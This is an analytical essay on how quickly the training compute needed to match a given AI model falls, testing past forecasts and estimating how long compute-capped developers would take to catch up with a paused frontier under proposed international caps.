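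Phi-4 was trained on about 700 tokens per parameter, 35 times the roughly 20 that is compute-optimal under the Chinchilla scaling laws. Under those laws, a model nearly four times as large could have reached Phi-4's loss with a ninth of the tokens and about 40% of the training compute, or roughly 3.7×10^23 FLOP, which is less than gpt-oss-20b took. The laws assume all tokens are equally useful and predict loss, not benchmark scores, so this is only a rough guide to how much further a developer could cut training compute. The larger model would also cost nearly four times as much to run.

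## Testing the trend against later events

A rate calculated from past models is useful for planning only if later models follow it, and so far the record is mixed. Extending the trend between GPT-4 and Phi-4 from the end of 2024 to May 2026 would have predicted that GPT-4-level training would take about an eighth of the lowest compute known by then. For a harder target, a public forecast from December 2025 was probably correct within its stated range, but Alibaba has not published the number needed to confirm this.

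### A forecast for September 2026

Scher used the estimate of 20× a year to make a testable prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index in Scher's data and took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to reach a score of 65 would be about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, with an 80% range from 1.9×10^22 to 1.9×10^24. The reader who had criticised Scher's method predicted 3×10^23, with a range from 6×10^22 to 10^24. That would be a 13-fold fall from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's compute, but the reader also thought that benchmark scores exaggerate real catch-up.

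Both forecasts look far too optimistic when judged only against models with published scores and compute estimates. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the open-weight models that score at least as high as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp include DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5. They took between 4.2×10^24 and 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train, and none took less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

The likely record-holders are two small Alibaba models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from February 2026 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from April, neither of which has a compute estimate. Both are mixture-of-experts models with about 3 billion active parameters. To settle the forecast, someone would have to show that one of them reached the target score and find out how much compute was used to train it.

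The score is hard to check because Artificial Analysis replaced three of the index's ten tests early in 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp links the two versions of the index, and it scored 32.9 in the spring of 2026, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek*. Both small models scored higher, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 37.1 in Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* (2026) and its successor at 43.5 in Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026).

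Later versions of the index use harder tests. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash* lists Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 32 points on version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Reasoning)* lists the same model at only 18, so it must use a different version.

Artificial Analysis replaced three of the index's ten tests and kept the other seven. The scores for DeepSeek's model come from LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)*. The scores for Alibaba's model come from Dataconomy, with two misplaced decimal points corrected.

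| Test | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 79.7 | 84.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.8 | 19.7 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 54.1 | 72.5 |
| LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 69.0 | 62.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 31.1 | 26.5 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 33.9 | 89.2 |
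| Average | 45.6 | 56.1 |

Without τ²-Bench, the lead of Alibaba's small model shrinks from 10.5 points to 3. The two models are therefore about equal on most of these skills, but Alibaba's is far better at the one τ²-Bench tests, which developers had started to train for.

The target score of 65 may also have been too high. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's scores on the ten old tests, as LLMBase lists them, average 57.1, not 65.9. Scher's figure may belong to DeepSeek-V3.2, the successor released on 1 December 2025. If so, a model could match the one in the forecast without reaching 65. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would have scored 64.4 on the old index if it had equalled DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the three discarded tests, so it may have just missed 65. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored six points higher on the new version and very probably passed.

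Epoch AI's index puts the models level. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, which covers the version that Alibaba runs on its own servers, gives it a score of 144, the same as in Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*. On the few individual tests listed for both, the small model does worse:

- They tie on one test of conceptual reasoning, and DeepSeek's model is ahead on another, by 88% to 83%.
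- DeepSeek's model made $1,034 in a simulated vending business, compared with $463.
- People comparing code rated DeepSeek's model at 1367 and Alibaba's at 1238. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means winning about two comparisons in three.

Training compute is the larger unknown. A model with 3 billion active parameters takes about 1.8×10^10 operations per training token, so each possible amount of compute corresponds to a number of tokens.

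| Fall over the year | Compute (FLOP) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (top of Scher's range) | 1.9×10^24 | 106 trillion |
| 3× (the older estimate for pre-training) | 1.3×10^24 | 70 trillion |
| 3.8× (top of the reader's range) | 1.0×10^24 | 56 trillion |
| 5.8× | 6.5×10^23 | 36 trillion |
| 13× (the reader's forecast) | 3.0×10^23 | 17 trillion |
| 20× (Scher's forecast) | 1.9×10^23 | 11 trillion |
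| 60× (the title of Scher's analysis) | 6.3×10^22 | 3.5 trillion |

Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. If it used 36 trillion again, the compute fell about sixfold in the year. Both forecasters expected a larger fall, but this is within both their ranges. Scher's central forecast would require Alibaba to have used less than a third as many tokens as for the previous generation, which seems unlikely. If reinforcement learning doubled the compute to 1.3×10^24 FLOP, the result would be outside the reader's range but still inside Scher's.

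Another developer may have reached the target with less compute without disclosing it. A low parameter count is not enough to identify such a model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index in August 2026, one point behind a model with 753 billion parameters (Willison, 2026). But because it is a dense model, training it on 36 trillion tokens would have taken 5.8×10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took.

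The forecast therefore cannot be settled until Alibaba publishes the token counts and the compute it used for post-training. Running the three discarded tests on both small models would remove the remaining doubt about the score. Even then, the result would be weak evidence of which forecaster had the better method, because Scher's range covers a factor of 100 and the reader's a factor of 17. The result is more useful for ruling out extremes, and a fall of 60× in the year looks very unlikely.

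### What a fit to the end of 2024 would have predicted

At GPT-4's level, the trend can be tested on models whose compute is known. Suppose an analyst at the end of 2024 had today's Epoch Capabilities Index and Epoch AI's current compute estimates. By then, four models had set records for the least training compute used to reach that level: GPT-4, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4. The analyst could have calculated from GPT-4 and Phi-4 alone that the compute needed was falling 5.9× a year, or fitted a line to the logarithms of all four compute figures and got 3.0× a year. The analyst could also have assumed no further progress after Phi-4.

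| Date | Extending 5.9× a year | Extending the fitted line | No change after Phi-4 | Least compute known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4.7×10^23 | 2.2×10^24 | 9.3×10^23 | 6.5×10^23 |
| August 2025 | 2.9×10^23 | 1.6×10^24 | 9.3×10^23 | 5.5×10^23 |
| May 2026 | 6.9×10^22 | 6.5×10^23 | 9.3×10^23 | 5.5×10^23 |

The last column includes Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b as matches, although neither has an index score. Without them, every entry in that column would be 9.3×10^23, and the assumption of no change would have been exactly right.

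Even with them, that assumption did at least as well as the 5.9× trend from August 2025 onwards. The trend's prediction was too low by a factor of 1.9 in August 2025 and by a factor of eight in May 2026. The fitted line's prediction for August 2025 was too high by a factor of three, because the three earlier models pull the line far above Phi-4. By May 2026 it was nearly right, but only because the line kept falling after the known minimum had stopped.

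The trend therefore did poorly at forecasting *published* records. This is weaker evidence about what developers could have done, because they had stopped aiming at GPT-4's level. Their efficiency gains should instead show up as higher scores at the same compute, as they do in two later models. Alibaba trained Qwen2-72B with 3.0×10^24 FLOP, and in June 2024 it came within a quarter of a point of GPT-4. Thirteen months later, Moonshot used the same amount for Kimi K2, which scored 140.6, 15 points higher. Kimi K2 doesn't reason at length before answering, so longer answers can't explain the gain.

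How much compute those 15 points represent depends on how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds. If it adds 15, as in the Llama 2 family, the improvement is about 8× a year. If it adds 6.5, as in Llama 3, the improvement is about 130× a year. The higher figure is hard to believe, but even the lower one shows no slowdown in 2025. Most likely, the compute needed to match GPT-4's scores kept falling after Phi-4 and nobody trained the models that would have shown it.

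The choice of start date is another source of error. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing GPT-4's training before releasing it. Counting from the end of training lengthens the interval to Phi-4's release from 1.75 years to about 2.35 and lowers the rate from 5.9× to 3.8× a year. Phi-4's own delay before release is unknown, but accounting for any delay would raise the rate again. Release dates are right for predicting when the public will get a model but less suitable for measuring how fast methods improve.

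### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, is a later target than GPT-4. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and the full model that December, and DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10^24 FLOP to train and gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4×10^25 for o1, so DeepSeek seems to have used a tenth of the compute.

OpenAI has not confirmed o1's total training compute or how much of it went into GPT-4o, the assumed base model. If the estimate for o1 could be off by a factor of 30, like Epoch AI's other "Speculative" estimates, o1 could have taken less compute to train than R1.

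R1 also fell slightly short. It scores 139.9 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 142.8 for o1, and DeepSeek's May 2025 update scores 142.2. The margins of error overlap, so either version may be as good as o1. Among open-weight models with compute estimates, the first to match o1 under the strict rule was a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, in July 2025. Its training took an estimated 4.8×10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the guess for o1.

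A tenfold gap between two models released six weeks apart can't be used to estimate a yearly rate. The gap could not have come from anything DeepSeek learned in those weeks, because most of R1's compute went into its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which was finished before the end of December. Adding reasoning training then raised the score by almost seven points with a few per cent more compute. The comparison mainly shows that two developers can need very different amounts of compute at the same time, and that a new technique takes little compute to add once others know that it works.

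R1 is a more useful starting point because its compute is well established. If the compute needed to match R1 fell 5× a year, the rate estimated for GPT-4's level, it should have been about 6×10^23 FLOP by late February 2026. The lowest documented figure for a model that matched R1 is much higher, at 3.0×10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2. But Qwen 3.5 Flash, released that month, scored five points above R1 and would have taken 6.5×10^23 FLOP if Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That estimate agrees well with the trend, but it depends on the same unknown token count as the September forecast, so it isn't independent evidence.

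### The lag between open and closed models

Many people instead measure catch-up by how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 index points for January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

To calculate the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. This test is generous, and requiring the open model's score to be higher outright raises the lag from four months to six. A rough check gives a similar answer. Epoch AI measured the frontier rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

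The true gap may be even larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading closed developers do not release some of their best models.

Cloutier and colleagues reach a more dramatic conclusion, that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones has halved with each era of language models. They divide the history of these models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of the era. In the reasoning era, R1's May 2025 update matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The halving implies about 17 months for the first era, when Llama 3.1 405B caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

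Three data points are few for a trend, and the result depends on which models are chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the agent benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it, which is well over half of 8.5 months. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3 70B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in April 2024, three months before Llama 3.1 405B came out. Cloutier and colleagues also admit that they prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their benchmarks. Catch-up has probably become faster since 2023, but the evidence is too weak to show that the time it takes halves regularly.

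The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI measures how far open models trail a moving frontier, while Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open developers take to match a fixed model. Open developers can match each model sooner and still stay equally far behind if the leading developers have also sped up.

The followers' training compute has been growing, so neither number measures a fall in compute. Moonshot used 3.0×10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2 in July 2025 and 5.8×10^24 for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. K2.5 scored 7.6 points higher, and judging by the Llama comparison, 2 to 4 of those points came from the extra compute. DeepSeek used three times as much compute for V4-Pro in April 2026 as for V3 in December 2024.

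A simple model shows how misleading the lag can be. Suppose the leaders have k times the followers' compute, both sides increase their compute by a factor of c a year, and better methods make everyone's compute g times as effective each year. The followers then trail by

lag in years = log k / log(c × g)

If the leaders have ten times the followers' compute, both grow their compute fivefold a year, and methods don't improve (g = 1), the followers stay 17 months behind. They match every model the leaders release, using as much compute as the leaders did. If the followers then double their compute relative to the leaders', narrowing the gap to fivefold, the lag drops to 12 months, still without any gain in efficiency. With the original tenfold gap and methods improving fivefold a year, the lag would be about nine months. Someone who saw only the lag could not tell whether it was shorter because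 of better methods or larger compute budgets.

In practice, the ratio k seems to have changed slowly. Epoch AI thinks the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much, and that this is why the gap in ability has also stayed fairly steady. The training compute of open models has fallen somewhat further behind the frontier.

The lag also includes time that no saving in compute can remove. A follower has to find out what the leader did, prepare the data and complete a training run, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. For comparison, a small academic team took seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and much of the work was reconstructing details that DeepMind had not made public.

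## Projecting the trend onto a paused frontier

If the leading developers stop training more capable models, their rivals have a fixed target to match. The best estimate is that the compute needed to match GPT-4 has fallen 5× a year. If the compute needed to match the leaders fell at the same rate, a developer with a tenth of their compute would catch up in about 17 months, and one limited to 10^24 FLOP would need roughly three to four years. Both estimates assume that the requirement falls as fast after a pause as before it, which is doubtful because the leaders supply many of the methods and teacher models that reduce it.

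### The catch-up formula

Let F be the training compute needed to match the leaders' best model on the day they stop, and C the follower's compute on that day. After t years the requirement has dropped to F/g^t, where g is the catch-up rate. The follower's compute has meanwhile grown to C × h^t, where h is its yearly growth factor. The follower catches up when the two are equal, so

years to catch up = ln(F/C) / (ln g + ln h)

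A compute-capped developer has h = 1, so ln h is zero. The table gives the wait in years for three gaps.

| Catch-up rate | Tenfold gap | F = 10^26, cap of 10^24 | F = 5×10^26, cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 5× | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 8.6× | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 20× | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

At a given rate, the wait is proportional to the logarithm of the gap, so a 500-fold gap takes only 2.7 times as long to close as a tenfold one. For the same reason, errors in F have a limited effect on the wait. If F is really twice the estimate, the wait grows by about five months at 5× a year. The rate matters more, since going from 3× to 20× a year cuts every wait by almost two-thirds. The fast rates can't be dismissed here, because most of them come from targets well above GPT-4's level, as the best models of 2026 are.

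The formula leaves out the time a follower needs to learn what worked and to complete a training run, which could add several months. It also treats C as the compute for the final run alone. A developer whose total compute budget is C must use some of it for experiments. If experiments double the total compute needed, the wait at 5× a year grows by another five months. A legal cap on single runs does not add this delay, because the developer can run as many smaller experiments as it likes.

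### How much compute the frontier takes

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The 500-fold gap in the table is based on that run, but it probably overstates how much more compute a follower needs. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute, so reaching that level already took only 10^26 FLOP.

Newer figures for training compute vary widely. OpenAI needed nearly 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, according to a New York Times estimate that Parekh (2026) repeats in *AI: AI Loops 101*. But Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish's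 figure includes post-training, as the forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, thought Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, could have taken more. He guessed 3×10^26 for the first Fable 5. So F for the best models of late 2026 is probably between 10^26 and 10^27. At 5× a year, a developer capped at 10^24 would need 2.9 to 4.3 years to match them.

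Measuring the gap in index points doesn't require knowing F. GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, scores 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 145 and probably took less than 10^24 FLOP. In Meta's Llama families, ten times the compute added between 6.5 and 15 points. By that measure, a 5× annual fall in the compute requirement raises scores at fixed compute by 4.5 to 10.5 points a year, which would close the 16-point gap in 1.5 to 3.5 years. The one good comparison at equal compute shows faster progress. Kimi K2 came out thirteen months after Qwen2-72B and scored 15 points higher, a pace that would close the gap in fourteen months.

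These shorter waits are a reason to doubt the upper end of the compute-based range. But they may themselves be too short, because small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

### Proposed caps

The 10^24 figure comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft agreement would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They set the cap low because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. They also expected models trained at the cap to be more capable, perhaps far more, by the time an agreement took effect.

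Other proposals are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four of them, by Scher, Al Ramiah, Miotti and Aguirre, set numerical limits on training. The last column of the table applies the formula to a frontier model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Wait under the cap at 5× a year |
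|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^24 | 10^22 | 2.9 years |
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 | – | 1.4 years |
| Miotti | 10^27 | 10^25 | None |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | None |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not pause anything today, because nearly every known model is below it. Even a cap of 10^26 FLOP might not cause a pause. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their safety duties to developers who train above 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic has been asking for thresholds of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026.

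Leaders could define a pause by ability instead of compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but objected that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pre-training loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Under a limit on loss alone, leaders could keep improving their models with more reinforcement learning, so the ability that followers have to match would keep rising.

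How a law counts compute matters as much as where it sets the cap. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) counts a teacher model's training compute toward the total for any student distilled from it. Training Phi-4 took 9.3×10^23 FLOP, just under Scher's cap, but adding the compute of its teacher, GPT-4o, would put it well over. Such a rule would prevent distillation from large models, provided inspectors could tell where a developer's synthetic text came from.

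To stop followers from reaching the paused frontier, the authorities would have to lower the cap as fast as the requirement falls, which makes h equal to 1/g and the denominator of the formula zero. If the requirement falls 5× a year, Scher's cap would have to drop from 10^24 to 4×10^22 FLOP after two years. During the third year it would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level under which the proposal requires no monitoring.

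### Followers outside the cap

A rival that has not joined the pause can also add compute. The right value of h depends on what limits it. With a fixed budget, its compute grows only as chips get cheaper, by 1.49× a year on Epoch AI's figures. If it buys a constant share of all AI chips sold, growth is about 2.5× a year. Training compute at the frontier has grown 5× a year. For a tenfold gap and a catch-up rate of 5×, these give:

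| Follower's compute | h | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Capped | 1 | 17 months |
| Fixed budget | 1.49 | 14 months |
| Constant share of chip sales | 2.5 | 11 months |
| Growing like the frontier's | 5 | 9 months |

The last row equals the lag behind a moving frontier when both sides expand equally, so an observed lag is also a forecast. If open-weight developers now trail by four to six months and carry on as before, they should take that long to match leaders who stop today. Scher and colleagues reach a similar figure using a different method. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China agreed to pause, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer might take a couple of years.

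In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would start pre-training its next frontier model at least six weeks late, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If the compute requirement falls 5× a year, six weeks lowers it by about 17%, which does little to help a rival with a tenth of the compute. A company that delays this long mainly risks losing ground to competitors of similar size.

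Amodei rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international deal. Lifland would pause research at once to gain time and show China that the offer of a deal is serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed.

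The formula supports Lifland's point about the lead. At no plausible rate would a paused leader stay ahead for years of an unrestricted rival with a tenth of its compute. The formula doesn't settle whether to pause, because a leader could treat such a short lead as a reason to negotiate or as a reason to keep going.

### Why the requirement might fall more slowly

The developers who matched GPT-4 with less compute had help from models better than GPT-4, such as GPT-4o, which was Phi-4's teacher. A developer trying to match the best existing model has no better model to use as a teacher. Distillation can still help a student approach its teacher, but none of the students DeepSeek trained from R1 equalled R1 on the reported tests.

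As a rough estimate, if stronger teachers accounted for a factor of four in the 23-fold fall from GPT-4 to Phi-4, in line with Epoch AI's view that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, the remaining fall is a little under sixfold in 21 months, or 2.7× a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes 2.3 years to close instead of 1.4, and a hundredfold gap takes 4.6 years.

Leaders can also withhold their best models. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch index, against 179.4 for the best model it had released. If the leaders paused with such models unreleased, followers could distill only from released models, which would be clearly worse than the target. Epoch AI also says distillation is unlikely to produce broad reasoning ability without large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial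 and error. Followers would have to build and pay for that training themselves.

A developer whose compute is capped would also lose the gains that grow with the size of the training run. Some techniques are hardly worth using on small models. Reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, would plausibly have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP can use what others have already discovered at that scale, but it might never find the next method that works only at 10^26 FLOP. The small-scale experiment with old and new datasets and model recipes found a gain of only 1.57× a year. If a pause left only that kind of progress, closing a tenfold gap would take about five years.

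Research itself needs compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the best methods, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by A. E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so halving the growth rate of experiment compute eventually halves the growth rate of A.

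A pause might stop the growth of E altogether. The equation then has a simple solution. If efficiency was growing at a rate s (in logarithms, so that 5× a year is s = 1.61) when E stopped growing, then after t years it has risen by a factor of

(1 + βst)^(1/β)

Progress continues indefinitely, but it is no longer exponential. The table shows the wait for four illustrative values of β, with progress starting at 5× a year.

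| β | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas get no harder) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.2 | 1.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 2.7 years | 11 years |
| 1 | 5.6 years | 62 years |

Under these assumptions, a small gap still closes within a few years, but a large one may stay open for decades. A leader who believed them would care less about the exact catch-up rate and more about whether the pause also froze experiments. A cap on the size of single runs would not freeze them. In 2024, OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research compute on the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest would still be available for smaller experiments under such a cap.

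The evidence for the equation is thin. Whitfill and colleagues wanted to predict METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. They tested one step in the argument, that time horizon rises as a power of training compute when methods are held constant. Across the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. Adjusting for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data raised the share explained to 95%.

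That result doesn't show whether experiment compute drives better methods. The researchers assume it does, but they call the assumption contestable and note that, by construction, it rules out runaway progress from software alone. In an appendix, they add research labour to the equation. Methods then keep improving as long as the labour supply grows, even if experiment compute does not.

### Why it might keep falling, or fall faster

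A pause does not remove the existing models that can serve as teachers for distillation. Nobody can recall open weights, and companies would presumably keep selling access to their released models. Followers could also aim slightly below the paused frontier, where they would still have stronger models to learn from. If a dangerous ability first appears well below the leaders' best score, the relevant catch-up rate includes distillation, much as it did for GPT-4.

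During a pause, research effort may shift towards efficiency, because researchers who can no longer train larger models will still have chips, salaries and reasons to publish or compete. Epoch AI observes that a shortage of compute already pushes smaller developers to take risks on methods that save it, such as DeepSeek's inventions of a more compact form of attention and a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs less compute. A failed experiment also wastes less when the training run is small. After a pause, staff at the leading developers would face some of the same incentives.

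Methods appear to have improved quickly in 2026. Anthropic's pre-training loss stayed at 0.279 across three models from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. But a faster fall in loss does not necessarily bring equally fast gains in ability. 机器之心 reports that the evaluation group METR found OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026, without a matching acceleration on the Epoch index. These figures also describe frontier developers, whose compute was not frozen.

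The largest upward risk comes from AI systems doing the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI as having begun to automate more of the work of building AI. In the equation above, this is a rapid increase in labour, which a cap on training runs would not prevent. Both a leader's and a follower's existing models could keep proposing and testing improvements throughout the pause.

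Researchers often measure the feedback by the returns to research. If doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency, the returns are 1, and above 1 progress can drive its own acceleration. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho argued in the February 2026 review for Epoch AI that they may be too low, because they assume that efficiency improves only 3× a year, or too high, because they ignore gains from larger training runs. Ho expects limited compute to slow progress considerably, but gave about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of progress in one year once AI automates AI research. At that speed, a 500-fold gap would close in under seven months, so a pause would offer only brief protection unless it also covered the use of AI in research.

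These arguments favour a slower rate for a follower that is under a strict compute cap and trying to match the most capable models. Such a follower is certain to lose stronger teachers and at least likely to face obstacles to experiments at scale. If AI does not take over most of the research, 2× to 4× a year seems a reasonable guess, and closing a hundredfold gap would then take 3.3 to 6.6 years. There is less reason to expect a slowdown for a follower that has a smaller gap to close and can keep adding compute.

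### Slowing down instead of stopping

A follower's prospects are quite different if the leader chooses to slow down. In April 2026 Ho concluded that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not make up the difference through efficiency while the leaders kept advancing. In that case, shared improvements leave the gap unchanged, so the follower needs gains that the leaders don't get.

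Ho found few advantages that smaller developers have over the leaders. Compute-rich companies can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The leaders can also copy ideas from smaller developers' papers. Developers who copy still have to experiment, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Distillation is the main exception, but Ho doubts that it is worth a full factor of ten.

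None of this protects a leader who has paused, because shared improvements no longer raise the level that followers must reach. Ho's evidence still matters to such a leader because it traces modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models to OpenAI and Google. A pause that stopped the leaders' research as well as their training would therefore cut off the source of many improvements that followers now copy.

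Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask a longer-term version of the question. They compare a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially with a "meek" one whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from better methods and cheaper chips, so the effective compute of each grows, by a factor of b a year for the frontier developer and a smaller factor of a for the meek one. The researchers call a performance measure P meek if

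P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0

as t increases, for every b > a > 1 and every starting amount of compute C₀. In words, the gap in performance eventually vanishes although the gap in compute keeps growing.

On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes because both end up close to the limit. On measures without a limit, under mild conditions, the gap vanishes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, as capability indexes roughly do, the gap widens forever.

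Whether improvement in an ability has a limit can depend on what the user wants from it. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes per check. That number cannot fall below zero, so this engineer will eventually see little difference between cheap and expensive models. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, which has no limit, and so will always want the most expensive model.

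Halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the compute under the Chinchilla scaling laws, so a follower's model with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute makes about twice as many errors. If the leader's model gets 2% of steps wrong, the follower's gets about 4% wrong, and they score 98% and 96% on a test of single steps. On a 100-step task where any error causes failure, the leader's model succeeds 13% of the time and the follower's under 2%.

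Whether a leading developer that slows down without stopping keeps its lead therefore depends on how the lead is measured. If a dangerous ability has a threshold, such as giving a novice enough help to make a particular weapon, low-budget developers will eventually reach it, so controls have to cover many actors. Controls can concentrate on a few companies if the danger depends on being ahead, as in a contest between attackers and defenders, because a leader that is still advancing can keep its advantage.

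A full stop removes this distinction. The leader's effective compute no longer grows, so a follower whose methods keep improving matches the leader on every measure, bounded or not. The measure affects only how soon the follower gets close. In the example, the follower starts two points behind on the short test but needs the whole hundredfold saving to match the leader on the long task.

### Limits on research

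Any positive rate of algorithmic progress eventually lets others catch up with a paused frontier, so a long pause has to slow that progress too. Peter Barnett of MIRI argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some limits on AI research to restrain development for more than a few months. Governments can reverse some failures, such as weak monitoring of chips, but Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a more efficient method.

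"A few months" fits a developer with no compute cap, or a very fast decline in the compute needed. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, even a decline of 60× a year leaves more than a year before a developer matches a model that took 10^26 FLOP. However, enforcement weakens from the start. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If the compute needed fell 3× a year, that limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and one chip after two and a half years to keep the same level of assurance.

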